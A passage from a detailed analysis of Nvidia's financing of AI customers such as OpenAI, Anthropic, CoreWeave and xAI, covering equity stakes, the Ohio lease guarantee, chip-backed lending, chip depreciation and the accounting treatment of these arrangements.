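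OpenAI would almost certainly have bought a great deal from Nvidia without Nvidia's investment, since it trained its models on Nvidia's chips for years before Nvidia became a large shareholder. The $30 billion investment is 5% of the roughly $600 billion that, according to Huang, OpenAI has committed to spend on Nvidia servers through 2030, so it cannot be the source of most of that money. Nvidia's guarantee for the site in Ohio, at up to $105 billion, is more than three times as large as the investment.

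Nvidia bears the loss on its OpenAI shares if OpenAI's value falls. When a company fails, its shareholders are paid last, after its lenders and landlords. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would also lose one of its largest sources of orders, so the investment adds to a risk that Nvidia already had.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has taken money from four companies that sell it computing or make the chips it uses. On November 18, 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's systems. They also announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

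Microsoft invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Microsoft $30 billion. Nvidia's return depends on whether Microsoft serves Anthropic with racks it already owns or buys new ones. If half of the $30 billion covers the cost of Nvidia's racks, as in the earlier illustration, Nvidia gets $15 billion of sales for an investment of up to $10 billion. That is a much higher ratio of investment to sales than in its OpenAI deal.

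The investment may have changed Anthropic's purchases more than OpenAI's. Anthropic had already built much of its computing around Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and its joint announcement with Microsoft and Nvidia presented the agreement as its first close technical partnership with Nvidia. But computing is in short supply, so Anthropic might have signed with Microsoft even without any investment.

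By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, to be paid in stages. In April 2026, it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached commercial milestones. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on AWS technology, including Trainium. That month, Google also agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Anthropic had announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs.

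| Investor and customer | Investment, $ billion | Announced or planned purchases, $ billion | Investment as a share of purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, letter of September 2025 | up to 100 | about 400, at Kress's figure per gigawatt | about 25% |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, deal of February 2026 | 30 | about 600 through 2030 | 5% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | up to 5 | 30 | up to 17% |
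| Nvidia and Anthropic | up to 10 | 15, if half the rent pays for racks | up to 67% |
| Amazon and Anthropic | up to 33 | over 100 in ten years | up to 33% |
| Google and Anthropic | up to 40 | about 276 | up to 15% |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because the purchases run over different periods and some are firmer than others. Google's row combines the $161.2 billion of TPU leases and the $114.5 billion cloud contract in Anthropic's prospectus. Google's own sales will be less than the $276 billion total because Broadcom and other suppliers will collect part of the lease money.

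If the milestones for Amazon's later investments include spending on AWS, Anthropic must send money back to Amazon, as a customer, to receive them. If the milestones measure Anthropic's sales to its own customers, Amazon is backing a company that has shown it can earn revenue, which is closer to an ordinary investment.

Any one of these investors is unlikely to have created Anthropic's demand for computing, because Anthropic buys from all of them and each could have lost its share to another. The investments probably influenced which chips Anthropic used more than how many. Google's and Amazon's investments therefore matter to Nvidia's margin, because Nvidia has to compete with suppliers that also offer capital.

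If Anthropic did badly, each investor would lose money on its own shares. The cloud companies would also be left with chips and buildings meant for Anthropic, although they could rent those to someone else if demand elsewhere held up.

### CoreWeave and xAI

Nvidia supports CoreWeave with both share capital and a promise to buy its unsold capacity, much like the combination that the Fed described. CoreWeave disclosed an order in September 2025, with an initial value of $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to buy the capacity its other customers do not take until April 13, 2032. Spread evenly over that period, the initial value is a little under $1 billion a year.

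In January 2026, Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares at $87.20 each. The two companies planned for CoreWeave to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that an AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would cost about $205 billion, and Nvidia's $2 billion would pay for about 1% of it.

The companies said that Nvidia's financial strength would help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings sooner. Money spent on land does not itself return to Nvidia, but CoreWeave wants the land and power to install Nvidia's systems, and the money it saves there is available for racks. Companies could easily avoid a definition that counted only money spent directly on chips.

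CoreWeave would have chosen Nvidia's chips in any case, because its business is renting them out, but it is uncertain how many it could have afforded. A neocloud's purchases depend on how much it can borrow, and Nvidia's promise to take unsold capacity reduces lenders' risk. With this type of customer, a modest sum from Nvidia could add several times as much in sales.

If CoreWeave cannot find tenants, Nvidia has to pay rent but gets the use of the machines. Any further losses fall on CoreWeave's shareholders, including Nvidia, until their investment is gone, and then on its lenders. Lichtenberg reported that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier portions of data center debt in general.

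The deal for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is easier to trace. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan to raise about $20 billion for a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI for five years. About $7.5 billion would be share capital, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion would be debt secured on the GPUs.

On those terms, nearly all the money goes to Nvidia's products, but Nvidia supplies only a tenth of it. The vehicle's assets could lose 37.5% of their value before its lenders lost anything, and by then the shareholders, including Nvidia, would have lost their entire investment. Other investors were putting in $18 billion at their own risk, which suggests they expected xAI to pay its rent. Nvidia's participation may have encouraged some of them, since no investor knows more than Nvidia about the future value of a GPU.

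### The number and size of the deals

Nvidia took part in a reported 129 venture deals in a single year, compared with 49 in 2023. The number of deals is a poor measure of circular financing because it gives a small stake in a robotics start-up, which may buy hardly any GPUs, the same weight as a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. It also leaves out guarantees and promises to rent capacity.

The amounts have grown much faster than the number of deals. Nvidia spent about 35 times as much on shares in the six months to July 2026 as in the same months of 2025. If it paid for all its OpenAI shares in those six months of 2026, they account for 71% of the $42.4 billion it spent. A few large contracts therefore matter far more than the other hundred or so deals.

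The Fed's total is too broad for a different reason. Lichtenberg reported more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees at seven companies, including Nvidia. These are the maximum amounts the companies might pay over many years, not discounted to present value. They include leases that hyperscalers signed for their own use. They may also include Nvidia's commitments to buy memory and wafers, which support its suppliers, not its customers.

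## Guarantees and loans secured on chips

In August 2026, Nvidia promised to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations at a data center campus in Ohio. This guarantee is the largest sum Nvidia has put at risk for a single customer, and it has cost the company nothing so far. The same month, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with investors who would lend more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, with chips as a large part of the security. By the end of August, it had paused some of the smaller deals it was working on.

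### How a guarantee makes borrowing cheaper

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a data center that it will rent to an AI lab for 20 years. The rent has to repay the loan, so the lender looks at the lab's finances. If the lab is still losing money, the lender might charge 9%. If Nvidia promises to pay if the lab does not, the lender depends mostly on Nvidia and might charge 6%. Both rates are invented, but Nvidia's 20-year notes, issued in June 2026, cost it about 5.6% a year.

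With equal yearly payments, the developer would pay about $1.10 billion a year at 9% and $0.87 billion at 6%, saving about $4.5 billion over 20 years. The lab should get some of that saving as lower rent. The lower rate is still a little above Nvidia's own because a guarantee has limits and conditions, and a lender may have to go to court to enforce it.

Nvidia pays nothing at the start because the lender supplies all the money. But the lab is as likely to fail as before. The extra three percentage points were the lender's charge for that risk, which Nvidia now bears. The guarantee will cost Nvidia no cash if the lab pays its rent for 20 years, but if the lab fails in the fifth year, Nvidia may owe billions of dollars for a building it doesn't own.

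### The Ohio campus

OpenAI will rent the campus, near Piketon, from SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI could take up to about 8 gigawatts there, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028. Nvidia has guaranteed leases for about 4.25 gigawatts, in nine phases, each with a 20-year term.

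Nvidia attached a form of the contract, with many figures blacked out, to the quarterly report it filed in August. According to the contract, SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia gave the guarantee. This is unusually direct evidence that Nvidia's support made a deal possible, at least at this site. Without the guarantee, OpenAI might still have rented space elsewhere and filled it with Nvidia's chips.

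Nvidia's exposure is small at first. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase to be finished in its fiscal 2029, which runs from February 2028 to January 2029. The amount at risk then rises with each new phase and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

The public version of the contract omits the schedule, but a simple example gives an idea of it. Suppose each phase accounts for a ninth of the $105 billion, a new phase opens every six months, and Nvidia's exposure to each falls evenly to zero over 20 years. When the ninth phase opens, four years after the first, Nvidia's total exposure is about $94.5 billion. Ten years later it is $42 billion. On these assumptions the exposure never reaches the cap, and most of the risk falls in the early 2030s.

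### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

The tenant's insolvency can trigger the guarantee, and so can its failure to pay, if SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it. Before then, Nvidia can pay on the tenant's behalf to prevent a default. After a trigger, Nvidia can take over the lease, name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or sell the building, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.

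If Nvidia doesn't take over the lease, it may owe a "covered loss amount" under the contract. The formula is blacked out, but the contract sets a guaranteed minimum value and defines the net proceeds of a sale, so Nvidia probably pays the difference between the two. If the guaranteed value were $10 billion and the building's sale netted $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantee as covering the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. This is only partly right. The contract is titled "Residual Value Guaranty", but Nvidia describes its obligation as limited to defined portions of lease and power payments. Nvidia also owes nothing while OpenAI keeps paying, no matter how much value the buildings lose.

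Nvidia would lose heavily only if OpenAI failed and nobody else wanted the space at a similar rent. The two are likely to happen together, because a slump that bankrupted OpenAI would leave other data centers empty too.

The contract gives Nvidia some protection. SB Energy has to pursue the tenant's parent company, which also guaranteed the lease, and any money it collects reduces Nvidia's limit. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise is worth least when Nvidia would need it, because OpenAI would have just failed to pay its rent.

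### What Nvidia gets in return

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026) treats this as a trade of credit for sales. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt, so the first set of racks for 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $170 billion. OpenAI would probably replace those racks several times during the leases.

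At a 75% margin, Nvidia's gross profit on the first set would be about $128 billion, more than the $105 billion cap. If OpenAI would have bought none of these racks without the guarantee, Nvidia could pay the whole $105 billion and still have about $23 billion of that profit left. If OpenAI would have bought them all anyway, the guarantee only adds risk. The second case was closer to the truth in 2026, when Nvidia could sell every rack it made.

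The exclusivity should matter more from 2028, when buyers will have more alternatives. Apart from the limited exceptions, neither OpenAI's own accelerator nor the TPUs it plans to buy can go into these buildings. Nvidia has reserved 4.25 gigawatts of OpenAI's future capacity for products it has not yet designed or priced.

### The cut in August

In late July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus and another $350 billion of financing for the chips. The agreement it signed in August covers only land, power and buildings. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the initial commitment had fallen from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

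The August guarantee comes to $24.7 billion per gigawatt, about as generous as the July plan's $25 billion, but it commits Nvidia to fewer gigawatts. Nvidia has an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more, which at the same rate would add roughly $94 billion and bring the total to almost $200 billion. Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, so it can first see how OpenAI's business develops.

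Under the new agreement, Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in the landlord, SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia therefore holds shares in both the landlord and the tenant whose lease it guarantees.

### Neoclouds and Lambda

Nvidia has also guaranteed data center leases for some neoclouds. The most it could owe under these guarantees was $3.5 billion in July 2026, the same as in January. This maximum falls as the neoclouds pay their landlords over five to seven years. The neoclouds have also set aside $712 million with a third party, enough to cover about a fifth of the maximum. Nvidia does not name the companies, so its filing does not show how much of the $3.5 billion, if any, supports Lambda.

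Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* that Lambda borrowed $917 million in August to buy chips from Nvidia and later signed $1 billion of private debt for another purchase. Dina mentions no guarantee from Nvidia on either loan. But Nvidia owns shares in Lambda and has reportedly agreed to rent servers from it, which should reassure Lambda's lenders even without a guarantee.

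Nvidia has sometimes signed data center leases itself. It has committed $20 billion to space that it expects to pass on to other companies, under leases of about 15 years that start between February 2027 and January 2029. Nvidia owes the rent until it finds companies to take over the space.

| Promise, July to August 2026 | Most Nvidia could owe, $ billion | What makes Nvidia pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
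| Ohio leases | 105.0 | OpenAI's affiliate defaults |
| Renting neoclouds' unsold capacity | 36.0 | Other tenants do not take it |
| Leases to hand on to others | 20.0 | Nvidia owes the rent until another company takes over |
| Neoclouds' leases | 3.5 | A neocloud defaults |
| Total | 164.5 | |

The $164.5 billion is about two and a half times the $65.3 billion that Nvidia earned after tax in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia could pay the full amount over a year or so if its profits held up. That amount is a maximum, and Nvidia would get the use of computers or buildings for some of the money. But a slump could trigger several of these promises at once while also cutting Nvidia's profits.

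### The plan to lend $500 billion

In August 2026, Nvidia signed memorandums of understanding with several large capital providers, which its filing does not name. The providers would set up lending platforms and raise more than $500 billion from other investors over time. Nvidia's customers and partners would use the money to build or rent AI infrastructure. Nvidia warned that the memorandums might not lead to final contracts.

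The lenders are supposed to judge the risk and supply the money themselves. Nvidia calls the platforms independent, but it keeps the option of providing "limited residual-value support", a partial guarantee of the equipment's future value, for part of some projects. Nvidia already had $3.3 billion invested in companies that finance infrastructure, and its filing does not show whether any of them are among the lenders.

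If half of the $500 billion were spent on Nvidia's products, it would pay for about a third of the sales Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. The platforms would probably lend the money over several years, so the share in any one year would be lower.

The safety of a chip-backed loan depends on the value of the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported in October that banks and investors seemed to value the chips and the infrastructure around them less than Nvidia did.

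This disagreement explains why lenders would want support beyond the chips, and Nvidia has looked for other companies to provide it. In late September, Dina, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia was in early talks with insurers about covering loans to neoclouds. If a borrower defaulted and its chips sold for less than the debt, the insurer would make up the difference. Nvidia was working on one version with the reinsurance broker Howden Re and had given at least one insurer data on how fast its chips lose value.

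An insurer's participation would be better evidence of the chips' value than Nvidia's own guarantee because the insurer doesn't profit from selling them. There is little sign so far that insurers could take part on the scale Nvidia needs. The Financial Times' insurance correspondent said that many large traditional insurers had reached their limit for exposure to AI companies. Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because few houses burn in the same year, but a glut of computing would reduce the value of every chip at once.

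### How long a chip keeps earning

Owners usually retire a chip long before it breaks, either because the rent no longer covers electricity, space and staff or because a newer chip could earn more from the same power supply. Nobody knows how long chips sold in 2026 will stay in use, and estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

CoreWeave spreads the cost of its accelerators over six years in its accounts, and Nebius uses four. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic. In its memo to analysts that month, Nvidia replied that its customers' usual period of four to six years matched how long they used the chips, and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used.

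How long a chip earns money matters a lot to a lender. Suppose a neocloud buys a $100 system with $20 of its own money and an $80 loan at 9%, which it repays in five equal annual payments of about $20.60. After running costs, the system earns $26.40 a year for as long as anyone wants to rent it. The table compares what the neocloud still owes with what the system would sell for if buyers wanted a 15% return on its remaining income.

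| End of year | Still owed | Value if it earns for six years | Value if it earns for four years | Value if it earns for three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $66.60 | $88.50 | $60.30 | $42.90 |
| 2 | $52.10 | $75.40 | $42.90 | $23.00 |
| 3 | $36.20 | $60.30 | $23.00 | $0 |
| 4 | $18.90 | $42.90 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $0 | $23.00 | $0 | $0 |

If the system earns for six years, the lender could sell it at any time and recover the whole debt. If it earns for four, it becomes worthless a year before the loan ends, with $18.90 still owed. If it earns for three, the neocloud owes $36.20 on a worthless system. The neocloud makes every payment on time until the system stops earning, so a lender who watched only the payments would see no problem. Even if the neocloud had saved the $5.80 a year it had left over, it would have only $17.40 after three years.

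A lender can protect itself by lending less. For the same yearly payments, it could lend $67 if it wanted its money back within four years, or $52 within three. A neocloud with $48 of its own money could buy one $100 system with a $52 loan, or 2.4 systems with an $80 loan on each. If Nvidia guaranteed that each system would still sell for $36.20 after three years, the lender that wanted its money back by then could safely lend $80. The guarantee would cost Nvidia nothing up front and could more than double what this neocloud buys.

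Rents in 2026 have supported the longer estimates of chips' useful life. In October 2026 a Hopper H100 still rented for a median of $2.74 an hour, although Huang had joked in March 2025 that nobody would take Hopper chips even for free once Blackwell chips shipped in volume.

But the same chip shows how badly lenders can misjudge this. The H100's rent fell 23% in the nine months to June 2025, to $2.36. A lender that expected it to keep falling at that pace would have predicted about $1.50 for October 2026, little more than half the actual figure. A lender that assumes the shortage rents of 2026 will last until 2031 could overestimate rents by just as much.

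Each new generation of Nvidia chips makes the previous ones less attractive to rent, and a price cut on new systems would reduce the resale value of those already installed. If Nvidia guaranteed resale values on a large scale, it would have to pay lenders after such a cut. That would give it another reason to keep its prices high, even when a competitor was undercutting it.

### The price of insuring Nvidia's debt

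Investors can insure themselves against Nvidia defaulting on its debt by buying a credit default swap, for which they pay a yearly premium. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, reported that the premium on five-year swaps reached 0.82% on July 27, 2026, or $82,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. That day's rise was the largest within a single day since active trading in the swaps began in November 2025.

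If investors would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the premium implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year. The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also want a profit. Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July, against $33.5 billion of notes. Some buyers may have used swaps on Nvidia as a convenient way to protect themselves against a general slump in AI.

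The timing still suggests that the financing worried investors. Constantin's report of the $250 billion guarantee appeared on the same day. Investors were also reacting to a wider round of deals potentially worth more than $750 billion, including an initiative with SK Group, the parent of memory maker SK Hynix. Huang called the charge of circular financing "ridiculous". The July price predates the smaller Ohio agreement, so it doesn't measure the risk that Nvidia finally accepted.

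The swap price also matters to the customers Nvidia supports, because Nvidia's guarantees would reassure lenders less if investors began to doubt its credit. Those doubts would probably arise in a slump, when the customers needed the guarantees most.

### The pullback from August 2026

In the spring, before Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee, Kress raised concerns inside the company about supporting loans to AI start-ups that were buying its chips, according to press reports summarized in *Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette Kress in the spotlight* (Estrada, 2026). She reportedly questioned how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees.

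*Nvidia's new boss is expected to rein in its AI financing* (Dina, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal account that Huang and Kress were questioning the return on some of the deals about a month after Nvidia announced its financing program in July. Nvidia cut the Ohio commitment after Kress became skeptical of it. Huang asked his staff to find a way to judge whether the guarantees to smaller companies were worth giving, which suggests Nvidia had given some of them without a settled method.

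By the end of August, Nvidia had paused some pending deals. At a conference in Berlin in October, Huang told neocloud executives to get their customers to pay upfront. A neocloud that collects a year's rent in advance can borrow less and needs less help from Nvidia. Its customers then carry more of the risk, because they pay sooner and could lose the money if the neocloud failed. Only well-funded customers can pay upfront, so smaller AI companies may find it harder to rent computers.

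Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. Kress, the interim chief executive in between, told analysts on the November 17 earnings call that the company was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" and would be "disciplined and selective in our support". She was describing future deals, but the Ohio guarantee and the promises to neoclouds stay in force.

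Nvidia's commitments fit this account. According to Shilov, its total commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in October, including $390 billion for supplies, which leaves about $150 billion for everything else. The comparable figure in July was $143 billion, if Shilov's total excludes the guarantees, as it seems to. Nvidia thus added little new support during the quarter but did not reduce what it had already promised.

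Nvidia can easily be selective about guarantees during a shortage, because when another customer is waiting for every rack, a guarantee brings few extra sales. The Journal reported that start-ups that had counted on Nvidia's money expected a larger pullback under Kress. But Huang had begun the cuts himself, so his return is little reason to expect Nvidia to reverse them.

The $390 billion of supplies could give Nvidia a stronger reason to offer guarantees. If demand weakens before it has used the wafers and memory it has promised to buy, it will have to choose between writing them off and helping customers borrow to buy racks made with them. New guarantees would look cheapest to Nvidia when its customers were most likely to default.

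## How the financing appears in Nvidia's accounts

If a customer that Nvidia supports gets into financial trouble, most of Nvidia's loss will appear outside revenue and gross margin, the two figures investors watch most closely. The table shows where a sale of racks, and the kinds of support that may come with it, generally appear under US accounting rules.

| What Nvidia does | First entry | Later entries |
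| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivers racks | Revenue, and a receivable until the customer pays | Cash |
| Buys shares in a customer | An asset | Gains and losses in other income |
| Guarantees a customer's lease | A liability at the guarantee's estimated fair value, with the maximum exposure in the notes | Gains and losses in other income |
| Promises to rent a customer's unsold capacity | Nothing except the total in the notes | An expense if Nvidia has to take the capacity |
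| Gives a customer longer to pay | A larger receivable | Cash, but later |

Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's latest quarterly report, its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to July 26.

### When a sale becomes revenue

The US revenue standard, ASC 606, lets Nvidia record a sale once the customer has control of the product, usually around delivery, as long as the customer will probably pay. Nvidia can do this before it receives the money, and even if the customer has found no tenants for the machines.

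By supporting a customer, Nvidia can record revenue from a sale that would otherwise be too doubtful to record. Suppose a neocloud with little cash orders $1 billion of racks, and no bank will lend to it without help. Nvidia could not record the revenue on delivery if it doubted that the neocloud would pay. If Nvidia guarantees a loan, a bank lends the money, the neocloud pays in full and Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue.

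A company also cannot create revenue by selling to itself. If Nvidia directs the main activities of a special-purpose vehicle and stands to gain or lose a lot from them, it has to include the vehicle in its own accounts, and a $10 billion sale of racks to that vehicle would not count as revenue. In July, Nvidia's maximum possible loss on the infrastructure financiers in its portfolio that count as special-purpose vehicles was $4.7 billion, including money it had promised but not yet paid. It concluded that it did not control any of them, so any sales to them count as revenue.

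### Payments to a customer

ASC 606 requires a seller to deduct payments to a customer from its revenue unless the seller gets something distinct in return, such as a service it could have bought elsewhere. If the seller pays more than the fair value of what it gets, which is roughly the price that independent buyers and sellers would agree on, it deducts the excess. If it cannot reasonably estimate the fair value, it must deduct the whole payment.

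Rebates are the simplest case because the customer gives nothing in return. Nvidia has long deducted rebates and marketing money for its partners from revenue. It owed $7.4 billion under such customer programs in July, up from $5.3 billion in January.

The accounting for rent is harder to judge because it depends on what a fair rent would be. Nvidia's reported $1.3 billion deal to rent servers from Lambda works out at about $3.70 an hour for each GPU. If the fair rent was $2.36, the H100 rental index price in June 2025, the service was worth about $830 million, and Nvidia should deduct the other $470 million from revenue. If the servers held newer chips that rented for $3.70 an hour elsewhere, it should deduct nothing.

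The same rule applies to shares. Suppose Nvidia pays a customer $1 billion for shares worth $700 million, and the customer buys $1 billion of racks. Nvidia should record the shares at $700 million and deduct $300 million from revenue. But if Nvidia judges that the shares are worth the full $1 billion, it records $1 billion of revenue. If it later finds they are worth only $700 million, it records the $300 million loss in other income, which does not reduce revenue or gross margin. Whether an overpayment is treated as a customer discount or an investment loss therefore depends on Nvidia's estimate of the shares' value on the day it buys them.

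Fair value is easy to estimate for a company whose shares trade every day. For a private AI lab, the best evidence is usually what other investors pay in the same funding round. But Nvidia and Amazon, two of OpenAI's suppliers, committed most of the money in its February 2026 round. Their sales to OpenAI gave them a reason to accept a high price, so that price is weaker evidence of fair value than one set by investors who sell nothing to OpenAI.

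If Nvidia paid 10% too much for its $30 billion of OpenAI shares, the excess was $3 billion. As an outer limit, if Nvidia overpaid by 20% for all the shares it bought in the six months to July 2026, and bought them all from customers, the excess would be $8.5 billion, or about 5% of its revenue for the half-year. An error of that size would matter to investors, but it could not explain the doubling of Nvidia's sales.

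The rule also leaves room for judgment about who the customer is. It covers payments to a customer and to anyone who buys the seller's products from that customer. A lab that rents time on Microsoft's machines may not count as having bought an Nvidia product. If Nvidia decides it does not, overpaying for the lab's shares would never reduce Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's July report lists "AI model makers" among both its direct and its indirect customers, but mentions no deduction from revenue for share purchases.

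### Stakes worth $99 billion

By July 2026 Nvidia's shares in other companies made up 31% of its total assets, up from 19% in January. They include stakes in suppliers, such as Lumentum and Coherent, and in customers. Nvidia doesn't publish the split between the two.

| Nvidia's shares in other companies | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Value on January 25, 2026 | 40.0 |
| Purchases | +42.4 |
| Sales | −7.2 |
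| Gains | +23.7 |
| Value on July 26, 2026 | 98.9 |

Nvidia records the publicly traded shares it owns in other companies at their market price. It keeps most private stakes at cost until the company that issued them sells identical or similar shares at a different price, or until Nvidia decides that the stake has lost value. If Nvidia pays $1 billion for a stake and the company later sells similar shares for 50% more, Nvidia raises the stake's value to $1.5 billion and records a gain of $500 million.

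This method tends to record gains sooner than losses. A lab that is doing well raises money often, and each round can produce a gain, while a struggling lab may delay raising money at a lower price. By July, Nvidia had recorded $9.1 billion of gains and $250 million of losses on its private stakes, though a real boom would produce the same pattern. Nvidia's description of the method also doesn't exclude rounds in which it buys shares itself, so its new investment could help justify a higher value for the shares it already holds.

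Nvidia recorded $12.5 billion of the half-year's gains on public stakes that it still held in July, and $7.5 billion on private ones. The rest probably came mostly from shares it had sold. The public gains are some evidence that Nvidia had not overpaid, since outside investors set those prices, though they did so in a boom. Nvidia could not have turned most of its public stakes into cash quickly, because short-term restrictions on selling covered $36.9 billion of the $47.7 billion total.

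The $23.7 billion of gains made up about 17% of Nvidia's profit before tax for the half-year, compared with 4% a year earlier. After tax at Nvidia's average rate, they accounted for roughly $20 billion of its $118.0 billion net income. Operating income, which excludes the gains, rose 19% between the April and July quarters, but net income rose only 2% because the gains fell from $15.9 billion to $7.8 billion.

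Nvidia's gains on shares seem to have nearly vanished in the quarter to October 2026. Its gross profit minus operating expenses was about $77.4 billion. Its net income of $65.3 billion implies a profit before tax of about $78.2 billion if the tax rate was unchanged. That leaves less than $1 billion for interest and gains on shares combined, although a slightly different tax rate would move the figure by a billion or so either way.

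### Guarantees and promises to rent

Nvidia treats its guarantees of neoclouds' leases as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether somebody defaults. It records them at fair value, which it described in July as "not significant". Its maximum exposure is $3.5 billion, according to the notes to its accounts.

Both can be right. Suppose the neoclouds have a 3% chance of defaulting each year, and Nvidia would lose 40% of the rent still owed. The expected loss is then 1.2% of the exposure a year. If the exposure falls evenly to zero over six years, the expected losses total about $126 million, under 4% of the maximum exposure. If the chance of default doubled, Nvidia would record about another $126 million as a loss in other income, and its gross margin would not change.

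When a seller gives a guarantee free as part of a sale, US rules generally treat some of the sale price as payment for the guarantee, which lowers revenue by the guarantee's fair value. If the seller estimates that value too low, it reports too much revenue. In the spring of 2026, Kress reportedly had doubts about how Nvidia valued its guarantees, although nobody has reported that the values were wrong.

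The Ohio guarantee, capped at $105 billion, appears only in the notes, because Nvidia signed it after the quarter ended. Nvidia has not published a fair value for it. Any value will depend heavily on assumptions, because the guarantee involves nine buildings, 20-year leases and a tenant that may be a very different company by 2035. For illustration, at the same 1.2% a year, an average exposure of $50 billion over 20 years would have an expected cost of $12 billion.

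Nvidia initially records nothing for its promises to rent up to $36 billion of neoclouds' unsold capacity. If it uses the capacity for its own research, the rent becomes a research expense, which does not reduce gross margin. Its research and development spending on computing rose 127% over the year to the July quarter. If Nvidia paid for machines it left idle, it might have to deduct the rent from revenue, because it would be paying a customer without getting a service in return.

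Nvidia may be paid for some of this support. In the July quarter, it received warrants, which it valued at $824 million, to buy shares in publicly traded companies. It did not name the companies or explain what they got in exchange, and it postponed recording most of the benefit. If neoclouds gave Nvidia the warrants in return for its promises, the warrants are a fee for taking on risk. Under some of the rental agreements, Nvidia can also earn a share of what the neoclouds charge other tenants.

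### Why receivables jumped

A receivable is money that a customer owes for goods it has already received. Dividing receivables by a quarter's revenue and multiplying by the quarter's 91 days gives the number of days of sales that customers have not yet paid for. The table combines Nvidia's July report, its report for April, the revenue it announced for January, and the October 2025 figures reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

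| Quarter ended | Receivables, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Days of sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 26, 2025 | 33.4 | 57.0 | 53 |
| January 25, 2026 | 38.5 | 68.1 | 51 |
| April 26, 2026 | 40.7 | 81.6 | 45 |
| July 26, 2026 | 63.1 | 96.2 | 60 |

Nearly all of the increase since January came in the July quarter, when receivables rose 55% and revenue rose 18%. If customers had paid as quickly as in April, they would have owed about $48 billion in July, $15 billion less than they did.

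Nvidia attributed the rise to longer payment terms on large multi-quarter agreements with customers that have good credit ratings. Its figures fit that explanation. Five direct customers owed 70% of the $63.1 billion, and the largest owed 22%, or $13.9 billion. Only one direct customer accounted for more than a tenth of the quarter's sales, buying about $15.4 billion. If that customer was also the largest debtor, it owed Nvidia for about 80 days of purchases, and if the largest debtor was a different customer, it owed for more than that.

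The timing of deliveries could also have contributed. Suppose every customer pays exactly 45 days after delivery, and Nvidia delivers 25% of the quarter's goods in each of the first two months and 50% in the third. Receivables at the end of the quarter would then equal about 57 days of sales, although nobody had paid late. Nvidia hasn't published monthly deliveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from their timing.

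In other companies, a jump in receivables has sometimes been an early sign of weak demand. A seller short of orders may offer easy terms so that customers buy early, which moves next quarter's sales into this one. Some customers may also be unable to pay. There is little sign of either problem at Nvidia. It received $15.6 billion in advance payments during the half-year, twice as much as a year earlier, and rents for its newest chips were rising.

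It's odd for a company that cannot meet demand to give its strongest customers up to a year to pay, when they could borrow cheaply elsewhere. Nvidia may have offered the credit in return for firm orders over several quarters, which would help it plan its own memory purchases. Or its largest buyers may have had enough bargaining power to get a concession, and Nvidia may have preferred one that didn't lower the invoice price. At an interest rate of 5%, a year of free credit is worth nearly 5% of the price. US accounting rules let a seller ignore that interest when it records revenue if the customer pays within a year, the longest that Nvidia allows.

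The longer terms and the gains on shares explain much of the gap between Nvidia's profit and its cash. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July 2026, or 63 cents for each dollar of net income, down from 95 cents a year earlier.

### Sales by country after Singapore

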